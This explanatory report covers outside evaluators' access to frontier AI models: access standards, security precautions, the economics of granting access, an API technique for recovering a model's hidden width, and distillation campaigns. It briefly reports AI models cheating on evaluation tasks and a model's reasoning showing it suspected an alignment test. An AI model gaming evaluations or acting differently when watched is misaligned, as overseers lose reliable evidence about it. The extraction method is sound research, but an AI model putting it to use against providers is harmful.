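State laws require more disclosure than access. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state in their reports on new models how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that gave outside evaluators no access could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act is similar. In April 2026 AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, endorsed an Illinois bill, HB 4705/SB 3261. Transformer describes the bill as building on both laws by verifying that companies follow their own safety policies. Illinois has since enacted a law on advanced AI, but it may not include the verification AVERI supported. Even a strict audit requirement of this kind would give an auditor access to the company's records without giving academics any right to study the model.

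## Proposed standards for access

AI companies usually give outsiders access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely made public, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Since 2025, evaluators, companies, researchers and governments have proposed standards that would make these terms more uniform.

With a shared standard, an evaluator and a company would not have to bargain over the same points before every release, which Charnock and colleagues expect would save the company's staff time. Readers could also tell how much an evaluator had seen. Suppose two companies each announce that an outside test found no serious ability to help with biological weapons. One evaluator had five days with the finished product, which refused many of the questions. The other had a month with a helpful-only version and the company's own test results. The month-long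 test is much stronger evidence, but the two announcements could use the same words.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a template for reporting such differences. Auditors describe six features of an audit's context and methods, justify their choices, and state their assumptions and limitations. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), adds that readers need this kind of information to judge an evaluation's quality, and other evaluators need it to repeat the work.

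### A minimum and a scale

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Its standard, AEF-1 (2025), sets "minimum operating conditions" for independent third-party evaluations. Conrad Stosz of Transluce wrote it with 25 co-authors, including staff of METR and AVERI.

AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". According to Charnock and colleagues, it also requires that evaluators get the system prompt, information about training, the company's earlier test results and what the company knows about the system's vulnerabilities, where relevant. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well. The minimum access therefore depends on the question. An evaluator measuring how often a product refuses harmless requests may need only the API, while one investigating whether customers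 could train the refusals away needs fine-tuning. This approach is sensible, but it leaves room for argument about what is sufficient, and Charnock and colleagues point out that AEF-1 does not specify concretely when each kind of access is necessary.

The standard applies only to evaluators that adopt it, not to AI companies. SecureBio, which helped write the standard and has adopted it, tests unreleased models in a form as close as possible to the one customers will use, including the tools and reasoning settings. It published a report on GPT-5.5 separately from OpenAI's. If most well-known evaluators insisted on the same conditions, a company could not easily switch to a less demanding evaluator. But refusing an invitation is risky for an evaluator that depends on them.

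Charnock and colleagues, researchers at several institutions, propose three non-binding levels of access for evaluators, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box access before release, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and the option to switch off safety filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over sampling, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and filters; fine-tuning towards any objective |
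| Training data | Topics included and excluded, subjects of safety training | Same as AL1 | Detailed contents of the datasets and how the company prepared them |
| Product configuration | System prompt, tools and permissions | Sampling settings and non-public tool configurations | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Company's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
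| Safeguards | List, design and measured performance | Same as AL1 | Filter thresholds, safety training data and rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with significantly greater capabilities, and AL3 when a decision to release a much more capable model depends on the evaluation results. They interpret the EU code as requiring signatories to provide at least AL1. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the British and US institutes part of it, including safety-filter scores. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried AL3's white-box access on a closed model.

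Charnock and colleagues' short description of AL1 calls its information "minimal", which is slightly misleading because AL1 includes details of safeguards that they class as "substantial" elsewhere in the paper. They include these details because the EU code expects evaluators to judge whether the safeguards work.

A company does not have to offer the same level of access in every row. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test, but a thousand pages of training records are of little use to someone with only a week to read them. Even a complete description of the dataset may not reveal a backdoor that white-box methods could find.

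### Guidance from companies and governments

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published a report on third-party assessments in August 2025. It describes what member companies do or have considered, and expressly does not prescribe standards. Companies may use outside assessors to check the companies' own tests, to test a model by other methods, or to supply expertise the companies lack. To repeat a company's test, an assessor may need a model nearly identical to the one the company tested, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. An assessor using its own methods may need only a representative version of the model and existing documents.

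The Forum's principles recommend giving evaluators no more information than the assessment needs, and only after they show that they can protect it. AEF-1 requires at least as much access as the question needs. These could be the same amount, so the disagreement is likely to be over who decides what the assessment needs, which the Forum leaves mostly to the company. The Forum's report gives evaluators no minimum testing period or right to publish. It also allows a company's own staff to carry out assessments by independent methods if they are sufficiently separate from the internal testing team, a much weaker standard of independence than Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues require.

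OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) mainly covers how to run and report a test. It recommends that evaluators state whether the test estimates what a model can do, compares models, or probes safeguards. They should also describe the tasks, the model version tested and its tools, the number of attempts and tokens allowed, and how they looked for cheating, refusals, flawed tasks and questions the model had already seen. OpenAI accepts that some details must stay confidential.

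These items can greatly change a result. OpenAI cites a hacking test by the British institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A report that gave only the score at 10 million tokens would have made the model look safer than it was. Excluding successes that involved cheating cut METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6.

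OpenAI says it also advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models, and gives them access to the models' reasoning where they need it to look for deception. Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows why access to reasoning matters. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but someone who saw only its answers would have had too much confidence in them. In 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples.

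In return, OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least one baseline test in Codex, its own coding software. This helps prevent them from underestimating what its models can do, but the playbook contains no terms on independence, testing time or publication. Most of its recommendations are for evaluators, and a company could endorse all of them while giving evaluators only three days to test.

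The governments' document is narrower still, covering only how third-party evaluators should run automated tests. *Best Practice* was published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the European Union, Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. Britain's AISI says the document was the network's first guidance of the kind. The guidance is advisory and does not bind companies or evaluators.

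Much of the advice prevents evaluators from misleading themselves. They should adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping 20–30% for the final result. For a test with 100 questions, that might leave 25. If a model's true score is 50%, the standard error on 25 questions is

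√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10,

or 10 percentage points, twice as large as with all 100. An evaluator may therefore need a larger set of questions or repeated trials, both of which take time and money. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and admits that it has not settled what evaluators with few resources should do first.

The document does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and it does not say what access a company should give. The institutes are also undecided about reporting. AISI describes a discussion in which participants left open what evaluators should share and how flexible a report template should be.

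### Security conditions and company-wide audits

Companies' main objection to deeper access is that outsiders could leak or steal something valuable. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to match security precautions to the level of access. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on three workshops and consultations involving a total of 39 experts, some from AI companies.

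The taxonomy has seven categories of risk. Someone could steal the model, learn enough to reconstruct its capabilities, alter it, or bypass its safeguards. An evaluator could accidentally expose information or have a password stolen, and access could continue after the evaluation has ended. The Access-Risk Matrix then gives each kind of access a rating of low, medium or high for each of these risks, and for the risk that someone uses the model to cause real harm. For example, reading a model's internals carries a high risk of theft, and changing them carries a high risk of manipulation. Sending prompts carries a medium risk of theft, because someone could use the answers to train a copy, and a high risk of bypassed safeguards.

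Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The matrix also does not measure how much risk an evaluator adds. Millions of customers can already send prompts to a released model and try to get past its safeguards, so an evaluator with the same access adds little risk. An evaluator with access to a helpful-only version that no customer can use adds much more.

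The precautions include screening evaluators, logging their sessions, making their passwords expire automatically, and preventing anyone from copying weights out of a secure environment. Some are the company's responsibility and the rest are shared. A list of precautions is more useful to an evaluator than a general refusal on security grounds, because the evaluator can ask which risk the company has in mind and propose a precaution against it. One proposed contract term, which requires data to be destroyed, could conflict with the international network's advice to keep full records of every test, so a contract would at least have to say what the evaluator may keep and for how long.

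*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of AVERI, is the most ambitious of the proposals. Auditors would examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They would interview staff and see model internals, records of training and computing power, and governance documents. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only part of the audit team would see it.

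The paper uses four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to grade how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions. These are separate from AL1 to AL3. At AAL-1, the best that current practice achieves, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and a broader view of the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

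It also proposes detailed terms for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when moving to or from the industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed, for instance after a major model update. These are recommendations too, but the paper suggests making audits a condition of government contracts, which would give companies a reason to accept them.

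### The proposals compared

The table's entries for AEF-1 come from descriptions by Charnock and colleagues and by SecureBio, and the other entries come from the documents themselves. A dash means that the source contains no specific term.

| Proposal | Access | Information | Time | Independence | Publication | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Sufficient for the question | System prompt, training, earlier tests, known weaknesses | – | A general aim | Transparency as a general aim | – |
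| Charnock and colleagues | Black-box to white-box | Four kinds, graded by level | At least 20 business days | – | – | Interfaces that protect the weights, temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements |
| Frontier Model Forum | Depends on the purpose | Minimum necessary | No figure | Independent judgment | – | Evaluator proves readiness first |
| OpenAI | Reasoning where needed | Advice on getting the best performance | – | – | List of what reports should contain | Exceptions for confidential details |
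| Hurel and colleagues | AL1 to AL3, with changes | Graded by sensitivity | Access ends on an agreed date | – | Disclosure coordinated with the company | Precautions for each risk |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Deep, in proportion to the assurance level | Training, computing power, governance, interviews | Periodic audits and continuous monitoring | Financial disclosure, standard contracts, cooling-off periods | Public summary or redacted report; full report for the board | Sensitive material shown on site |
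| International network | – | – | – | – | Advice on recording methods and uncertainty | – |

The documents closest to the companies, from the Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI, say the most about methods and the least about what evaluators can insist on. Only the EU code sets a minimum period in the table. Combining the proposals would produce a fairly complete standard, but would require settling a disagreement over the scale. Charnock and colleagues put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL1, while Hurel and colleagues put both at AL2, although they say they are using the same scale.

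### METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol on the scale

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how the scale works. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought, a guide to its coding software, and answers to METR's questionnaire about risk.

METR's model access rates as AL1. It was deep access by the industry's standards, but all of it counts as black-box, including the version without safeguards and the raw chain of thought. For AL2, METR would have needed log-probabilities, fine-tuning on its own data, control over sampling and the responses of the safety filters, and it listed none of these. It did not list checkpoints from earlier in training either, so strictly speaking it may not have had everything in AL1. Under Hurel and colleagues' version of the scale, the chain of thought alone would count as AL2.

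**The information on METR's list mostly fits AL1, with gaps.** Charnock and colleagues treat a company's assurances about its own results as the lowest level of disclosure, and cite OpenAI's assurance to METR about GPT-5 as an example. The questionnaire answers seem to belong at that level too. The guide to the coding software covers some of the product's configuration, and might reach AL2 if it included non-public settings. AL1 also requires information about the topics in the training data and about the design and measured performance of the safeguards, but nothing on METR's list clearly covers either.

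METR's access would qualify as AL1 only if it lasted at least 20 business days. The list of what OpenAI supplied is not enough to establish that. METR had access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks (10 business days), which would fall below AL1 even with full access to the model's activations.

A single overall grade would hide most of this. "AL1" sounds like ordinary API access, but it includes a helpful-only model. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* quotes the British institute's list of what evaluators need, which puts that kind of model first. Reports should therefore grade each row separately and list what the evaluator received.

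The scale also leaves out who controls the report. If OpenAI had given METR white-box access and all its training records under the same contract terms, the evaluation would have reached AL3 in those rows, but OpenAI could still have blocked conclusions based on them.

### Would the minimum become the maximum?

Once a company meets a published minimum, it has less reason to offer more. It could refuse an evaluator's request for log-probabilities by pointing out that AL1 does not include them. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of a related danger, that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind changes in the industry.

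A minimum can do harm where practice is already better, so it should not replace existing agreements that give evaluators more, such as METR's access at Anthropic. This is not yet the main problem, at least for testing time. Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, and a fixed period of 20 days would have given METR twice as long as it had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

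Supporters can also answer that the proposals set several levels of access and require deeper access for riskier models. But a company may not know how dangerous a model is until someone has tested it thoroughly. If it underestimates the danger, it will choose too low a level of access, and the shallow test may seem to confirm its judgment. A standard could require deeper access whenever the first results come close to a danger threshold, but this would help only if evaluators started early enough to run a second round of tests.

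Someone also has to keep the requirements up to date and check that auditors apply them properly. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit to supervise the auditors, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of listed companies in the United States. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This is a better safeguard against superficial audits than adding more requirements, but no such body exists for AI.

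### Researchers without a contract

Most of these proposals cover evaluators who work with a company's agreement, often before a model's release. They offer little to an academic who wants to study a model already on sale, or to a journalist who does not want to reveal a story to the model's maker. Hurel and colleagues include independent researchers, but their proposed precautions assume a contract or a written understanding with the company. These precautions, which a large nonprofit can manage more easily than a doctoral student can, include checking an evaluator's security before granting access and requiring evaluators to report dangerous capabilities to the company within a set number of hours.

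Rules could reasonably differ by type of access, because someone who studies the public product does not need the same checks as someone who gets a helpful-only version, and would gain more from a safe harbour. Participants in a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* called for both safe harbours and more standardisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established best practices. If established organisations write those practices for themselves, newcomers without the staff or equipment to comply could lose the protection.

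The advice on methods is easier to share, since a student with an ordinary account can follow the international network's guidance on keeping the final questions separate, or use OpenAI's list to describe a test. The cost of a thorough test is still a barrier. At the median input price of $2 per million tokens, a run of 100 million tokens costs at least $200, so five runs would use up a standard $1,000 grant. Researchers with less money can disclose their smaller budget, but a company can then dismiss their results as a poor measure of what the model can do.

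A standard for researchers without contracts would need different terms from one for invited evaluators. It would have to specify how long a provider keeps old model versions available, whether its API returns log-probabilities, and who hears an appeal when the provider suspends a research account. Bucknall and Trager recommended the first two in 2023, and Longpre and colleagues outlined an appeals process in 2024.

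## Why providers grant or refuse access

Where no law requires access, a provider follows an access standard only if it expects to gain from it. Outside researchers may leak its secrets, take up its staff's time or find something embarrassing. But they may also find a flaw before criminals do, or convince a customer that the model is safe. Companies do not publish what they expect to gain or lose, but there is some evidence on most of these risks and benefits.

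### How an API can leak a trade secret

Researchers want log-probabilities because these save a great deal of sampling, but they can also reveal how a provider built its model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used them to find the hidden width of several OpenAI models.

To choose the next token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list x of h numbers. This h is the hidden width, and it gives a rough idea of the model's total size. The model multiplies x by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary,

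z = Wx,

and converts the scores into probabilities. A vocabulary might contain 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand.

Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the h columns of W. Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a hidden width of two. Each list of scores is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one flat plane, because W has only two columns to combine. Anyone who collects enough points can see the plane and conclude that h is two. For a real model with varied prompts,

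rank of [z₁ z₂ … zₙ] = h, once n is at least h.

Rounding errors push the points slightly off the plane, so Carlini and colleagues measured how far the points spread in each direction and looked for a sharp drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 directions.

OpenAI's API did not return all the scores. It returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and had a setting called logit bias that let customers add a number to any token's score. The researchers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which brought them into the top five beside the token that was already the most likely. If p₀ is the probability of that token and p₁ the probability of a promoted one, the difference between their original scores is

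z₁ − z₀ = (log p₁ − log p₀) − B.

The researchers repeated this for other tokens and prompts until they had enough scores to find the width. They could also work out W itself from the same data, apart from an unknown linear transformation.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
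| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The method recovers only the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences. They had OpenAI's permission, deleted the data afterwards, and agreed not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. They did publish the widths of ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), because OpenAI had already withdrawn these models and secrecy no longer mattered.

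The researchers warned the affected providers in December 2023. Their accompanying post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, says that Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies made it harder to combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which made the attack more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

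Researchers also lost ways to measure token probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user explains that the bias still affects which token the model picks but no longer changes the log-probabilities it returns. The user had relied on the old behaviour to read the probabilities of particular tokens, as someone might to compare "yes" with "no". In 2023 OpenAI had also stopped returning log-probabilities for text that the customer supplies, so a researcher can no longer measure the probability of a chosen answer in one pass.

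When any customer could find the width of OpenAI's ada model for a dollar, letting a researcher do so added almost no risk. OpenAI and Google had good reason to restrict the API features that revealed it to the general public, but they could have kept those features for vetted researchers. Some leaks will probably remain. Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed only one API call to tell which number format a model uses for its scores (*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*).

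### Distillation

Providers worry more about distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, saves the answers, and fine-tunes its own model to answer the same way. The developer needs only an account, not the stronger model's weights. AI companies routinely distill their own models to produce smaller, cheaper versions.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. According to a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, allegedly using resellers to hide their identities. The agencies call distillation itself a legitimate and useful technique.

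Providers have a lot of money at stake. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. It also notes disagreement about how much distillation helps. A stronger model's answers do not always improve the model trained on them, and distillation may contribute little to reinforcement learning.

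The raw chain of thought is especially valuable to a distiller because it shows how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, that manipulated models into reproducing their hidden reasoning. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarises OpenAI's later report, *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In OpenAI's tests, models trained on exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries of it. The company also reported that one kind of extraction attempt succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and only 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

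These defences have side effects. If a user edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API now drops the reasoning that came after it, which could interfere with experiments that change one detail of a conversation and let the model continue. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. Invited evaluators can still get it from OpenAI, but researchers with ordinary accounts, like other customers, cannot.

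### Why research can look like distillation

The agencies advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for traffic on the scale of a large business. A researcher who receives a grant and runs one big experiment can fit both patterns.

A comparison of volumes shows how little the number of requests proves. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. A researcher who takes 30,000 samples to catch one rare failure sends 45 times as many. Taking 30,000 samples for each of the 313 harmful requests in Angell and colleagues' benchmark, at 700 tokens per exchange, would use

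313 × 30,000 × 700 ≈ 6.6 billion tokens.

"Billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" is how the agencies describe what the six Chinese companies took.

The content of the requests is a better clue to whether a user is distilling the model, that is, using its answers to train another one. Answers to the same request sent 30,000 times would be of very little use for training another model, so a provider should be able to recognise that kind of study as research. A broad capability test is harder to distinguish from distillation because it consists of many different problems in coding or mathematics, often with a request to explain each step. Researchers also use strong models to grade the answers of other models, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that distillers exploit this practice to collect reasoning.

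U.S. agencies recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the altered answers could have shallower reasoning, and that the provider would not tell the account holder. The agencies' advisory makes an exception for safety researchers and third-party evaluators, who should be told of any change, but the provider can only tell them if it knows who they are. A doctoral student with an ordinary account who is mistaken for a distiller could unknowingly measure a deliberately weakened model and publish the result as a fact about the normal one.

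Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have reduced the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. That is a large gain for the company, but outsiders would also need to know how many honest users' accounts these methods affect to judge how much they hinder research.

### Misuse, staff time and delay

Misuse is the most serious objection to supplying a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to prepare a cyberattack. An honest evaluator could also lose the password or store a working jailbreak carelessly. Victims outside the company would bear most of the harm, so the danger is greater than the provider's own losses.

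Evaluators who work with several companies pose another risk, because they may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Someone who has seen how one company monitors its agents can hardly forget it when advising another. The public may benefit when safety methods spread this way, but a company that spent years on a training method would object to its competitors learning it.

The demands on staff time are more certain. OpenAI's staff had to answer METR's questions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and review its report, and METR interviewed Anthropic's staff. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may have no staff with experience in setting up secure access, or may need them for other work. They suggest giving evaluators a single contact person, as other industries do.

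Companies also care about release dates. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Opus 4.6 without waiting for a formal assessment by Apollo Research. A delay costs a company more if customers can buy a rival's new model in the meantime.

### Embarrassment and legal exposure

A finding can embarrass a company even if it reveals no secrets and doesn't help criminals. Charnock and colleagues include damage to a company's reputation among the risks of deeper access. Midjourney banned people who documented copied film scenes in its images, which suggests how strongly some companies react. But a true and embarrassing finding is often useful to everyone else. If customers switch to a safer product because of it, their benefit partly offsets the provider's loss.

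Giving researchers access also carries a legal risk, because a study of how much text a model has memorised would produce the kind of evidence used in a lawsuit over training data. In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training models on its articles, and its complaint included outputs that repeated some of them almost word for word. OpenAI replied in court that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these outputs, and had used prompts that broke the terms of use.

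A list of the training data could be even more damaging. US law normally allows at least $750 in damages for each registered work infringed. If a list showed 100,000 infringed books, the authors could claim at least $75 million. The company could make evaluators sign a confidentiality agreement, but a court can still order the evaluators to hand over documents.

It is hard to tell how much fear of lawsuits influences access. Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading company that had given evaluators more than general information about its training data, such as which topics were included and excluded. Companies might withhold the details because they fear lawsuits, or because they want to hide from competitors how they select and clean their data.

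### What the provider gains

The best-supported benefit of granting access is the early discovery of flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave Google and OpenAI about three months to close a leak that criminals or competitors could also have found. The British institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 before its launch, and METR found holes in Anthropic's monitoring that the company had missed. Deeper access can also prevent false alarms, since evaluators with more time and context are less likely to overstate a danger.

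Much of this work costs the provider little. Fourteen researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, warned OpenAI about its API in their paper. METR does not charge Anthropic for its team's work. Few companies could hire all the specialists in biology, cybersecurity and deception who now test their models from outside, and some of them would not want to work for an AI company.

An outside evaluation can also persuade customers and regulators. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders make it harder for a company to report only its best results. Companies evidently see some value in these evaluations, since they quote evaluators in their system cards, but the effect on sales is hard to estimate. An evaluation's value also depends on whether readers believe the evaluator could have reported bad news.

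Companies that signed the EU code grant access partly to comply with it. Others may hope to shape future rules. A company that already admits evaluators can tell lawmakers which requirements are practical, and may end up with rules that resemble its existing practices. The evidence for this motive is indirect. The White House discussed its testing framework with the leading AI companies, and Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a law requiring embedded evaluators after inviting some in, but neither fact proves that granting access gave a company influence.

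Charnock and colleagues note that companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires, and infer that the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the drawbacks. This inference goes a little too far, because a company that volunteers for a two-week black-box test shows only that it considers that test worthwhile. It may still be right, from its own point of view, to refuse a two-month test with access to activations.

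### A simple model of the decision

Let b be the provider's own benefit from a particular study and c its own cost. B and C are the benefits and costs to everyone else, including the public and rival companies. A provider that considers only its own interests grants access if

b > c,

while the study is worth doing for society as a whole if

b + B > c + C.

A provider will refuse some worthwhile studies. Suppose an outside laboratory wants a month of white-box access to an unreleased model. The figures in the table are invented.

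| Invented figures, in $ million | Provider | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found early | +1.6 | +4.0 |
| Credibility and free expert work | +1.4 | 0 |
| Rivals fix the same flaws | 0 | +1.5 |
| Staff time and secure equipment | −1.2 | 0 |
| Risk of leaked trade secrets | −2.0 | 0 |
| Delayed release | −1.0 | 0 |
| Embarrassment and lawsuits | −0.8 | 0 |
| Risk of misuse | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | −2.0 | +5.0 |

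The $2 million for leaks is a 1% chance of losing $200 million. The provider would lose $2 million on average, so it refuses, even though society as a whole would gain $3 million. The true gain may be larger, because some of the provider's losses benefit others, such as a rival that learns a trade secret. But if the secret helps someone build a dangerous model faster, the public may lose as well.

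A common standard reduces the provider's costs. Suppose that a ready-made contract and security plan save $0.5 million in staff time and reduce the chance of a leak from 1% to 0.6%, which is worth $0.8 million. Customers can also compare the result with other companies' results, which adds $0.4 million in credibility. The provider's expected loss falls to

2.0 − 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.4 = $0.3 million.

It still refuses, but now a small additional incentive would be enough.

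A government or foundation could provide that incentive with a subsidy of just over $0.3 million if the standard were in place, or more than $2 million if it were not. Giving researchers free computing, as NAIRR does, would not change this provider's decision, because the cost of tokens is not its reason for refusing. The subsidy would have to go towards the provider's own costs, such as a secure testing facility or insurance against leaks.

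A legal duty to grant access makes refusal expensive. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. If refusing access carried even a 1% chance of the maximum fine, the expected penalty would be $3 million, so the provider would prefer to grant access and lose $2 million. A duty that applies to all companies also reduces the cost of delay, because customers cannot turn to a rival that skipped the test. But a provider that grants access only to avoid a fine will look for the cheapest kind of access that satisfies the law.

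The same calculation can also justify refusing access. Suppose access would bring the provider a benefit of 3 (b) and a loss of 2 (c), and bring everyone else a benefit of 4 (B) and a loss of 10 (C). The provider would grant access because it gains 1, but society as a whole would lose 5. This might happen if a company eager for good publicity gave a helpful-only model to an evaluator with poor security.

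### Why credits are common and internals are rare

A $1,000 credit grant costs the provider at most $1,000, and less if its API prices include a profit. Credits give researchers the same access as paying customers, so the grant adds almost no risk of a leak. A little goodwill or an occasional useful finding is enough to make the grant worthwhile for the provider, which can also stop offering credits at any time.

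Access to internals is different because the risk grows with every team. If each team has an independent 1% chance of causing a serious leak, the chance that at least one of n teams does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The risk is about 5% with five teams and about 63% with 100. The benefits grow more slowly, because the hundredth team will repeat some of the others' work and its approval will add little to the company's credibility.

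Providers have reason to reserve the deepest access for a few bodies that regulators and journalists already know. A report by METR or the British institute carries more weight than an equally good one from an unknown university group, while the risk of a leak may be the same. Government institutes can also offer goodwill from the state and expertise in classified subjects. Newcomers are at a disadvantage because they need a record of protecting confidential information, which they can't build until someone trusts them with it.

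Retired models fit this explanation less well. OpenAI did not object to publishing the widths of ada and babbage after it withdrew the models, which suggests that some secrets lose their value quickly. Deep access to a two-year-old model should therefore carry much less commercial risk for a provider than access to its current one, and it would still help researchers develop methods. Such access probably remains rare partly because the provider also benefits less from it, since few customers or regulators care whether an obsolete model is safe. A modest subsidy might therefore do more to open up retired models than flagship ones.

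### Public relations or caution?

Some evidence supports the cynical view that companies seek as much good publicity as they can get while giving as little access as possible. OpenAI's chief executive promised to follow Anthropic's example on embedded evaluators, but OpenAI then agreed to narrower arrangements. Companies also usually decide who tests their models. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment. Kembery and colleagues warn that companies may lack the incentive to manage access responsibly, especially where doing so conflicts with their duties to shareholders.

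A company can want good publicity and still allow serious testing. A test persuades sceptical readers only if it could have gone badly, so a company that wants lasting credibility has to accept some risk of bad news. METR, for example, has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a warning threshold. That finding is just as useful even if Anthropic gave METR access partly for good publicity.

Caution also has better grounds than the word "publicity" suggests. Some outsiders would misuse access, as the distillation campaigns show, and a stolen model cannot be recalled. Evaluators can answer part of this concern by showing that they protect what they receive. In February 2026, METR described its own precautions:

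- It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR.
- Each unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.
- Only the researchers on an evaluation can generate or read that model's outputs, and they work on a private copy of METR's code.
- New staff undergo background checks and practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations.
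- METR allows only approved software on its computers, records activity on most of its platforms, and has its security tested at least once a year.

Some of the rules deal with less obvious leaks. Staff should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because someone who hears enough denials can work out by elimination which models it does have. They should also avoid betting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of, and keep sensitive names out of calendar entries shown on screens outside meeting rooms.

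These precautions protect better against accidents than against a dishonest employee. Restricting each project to a few people limits what such an employee could take, but those few still see the material. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which means an auditor examined the design of its security controls at one point in time. A Type II report, which covers how well the controls worked over several months, would be stronger evidence. Even so, METR's precautions are specific enough that a company that doubts them could say what it wants changed.

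METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies, and to avoid sweeping comparisons between the companies outside official statements. As a result, the people who have seen the most often can't publicly correct misleading claims.

Too much caution can also be dangerous. Kembery and colleagues argue that if today's models pose little risk and later ones may pose more, now could be a critical time for safety research, and restricting access could waste that time.

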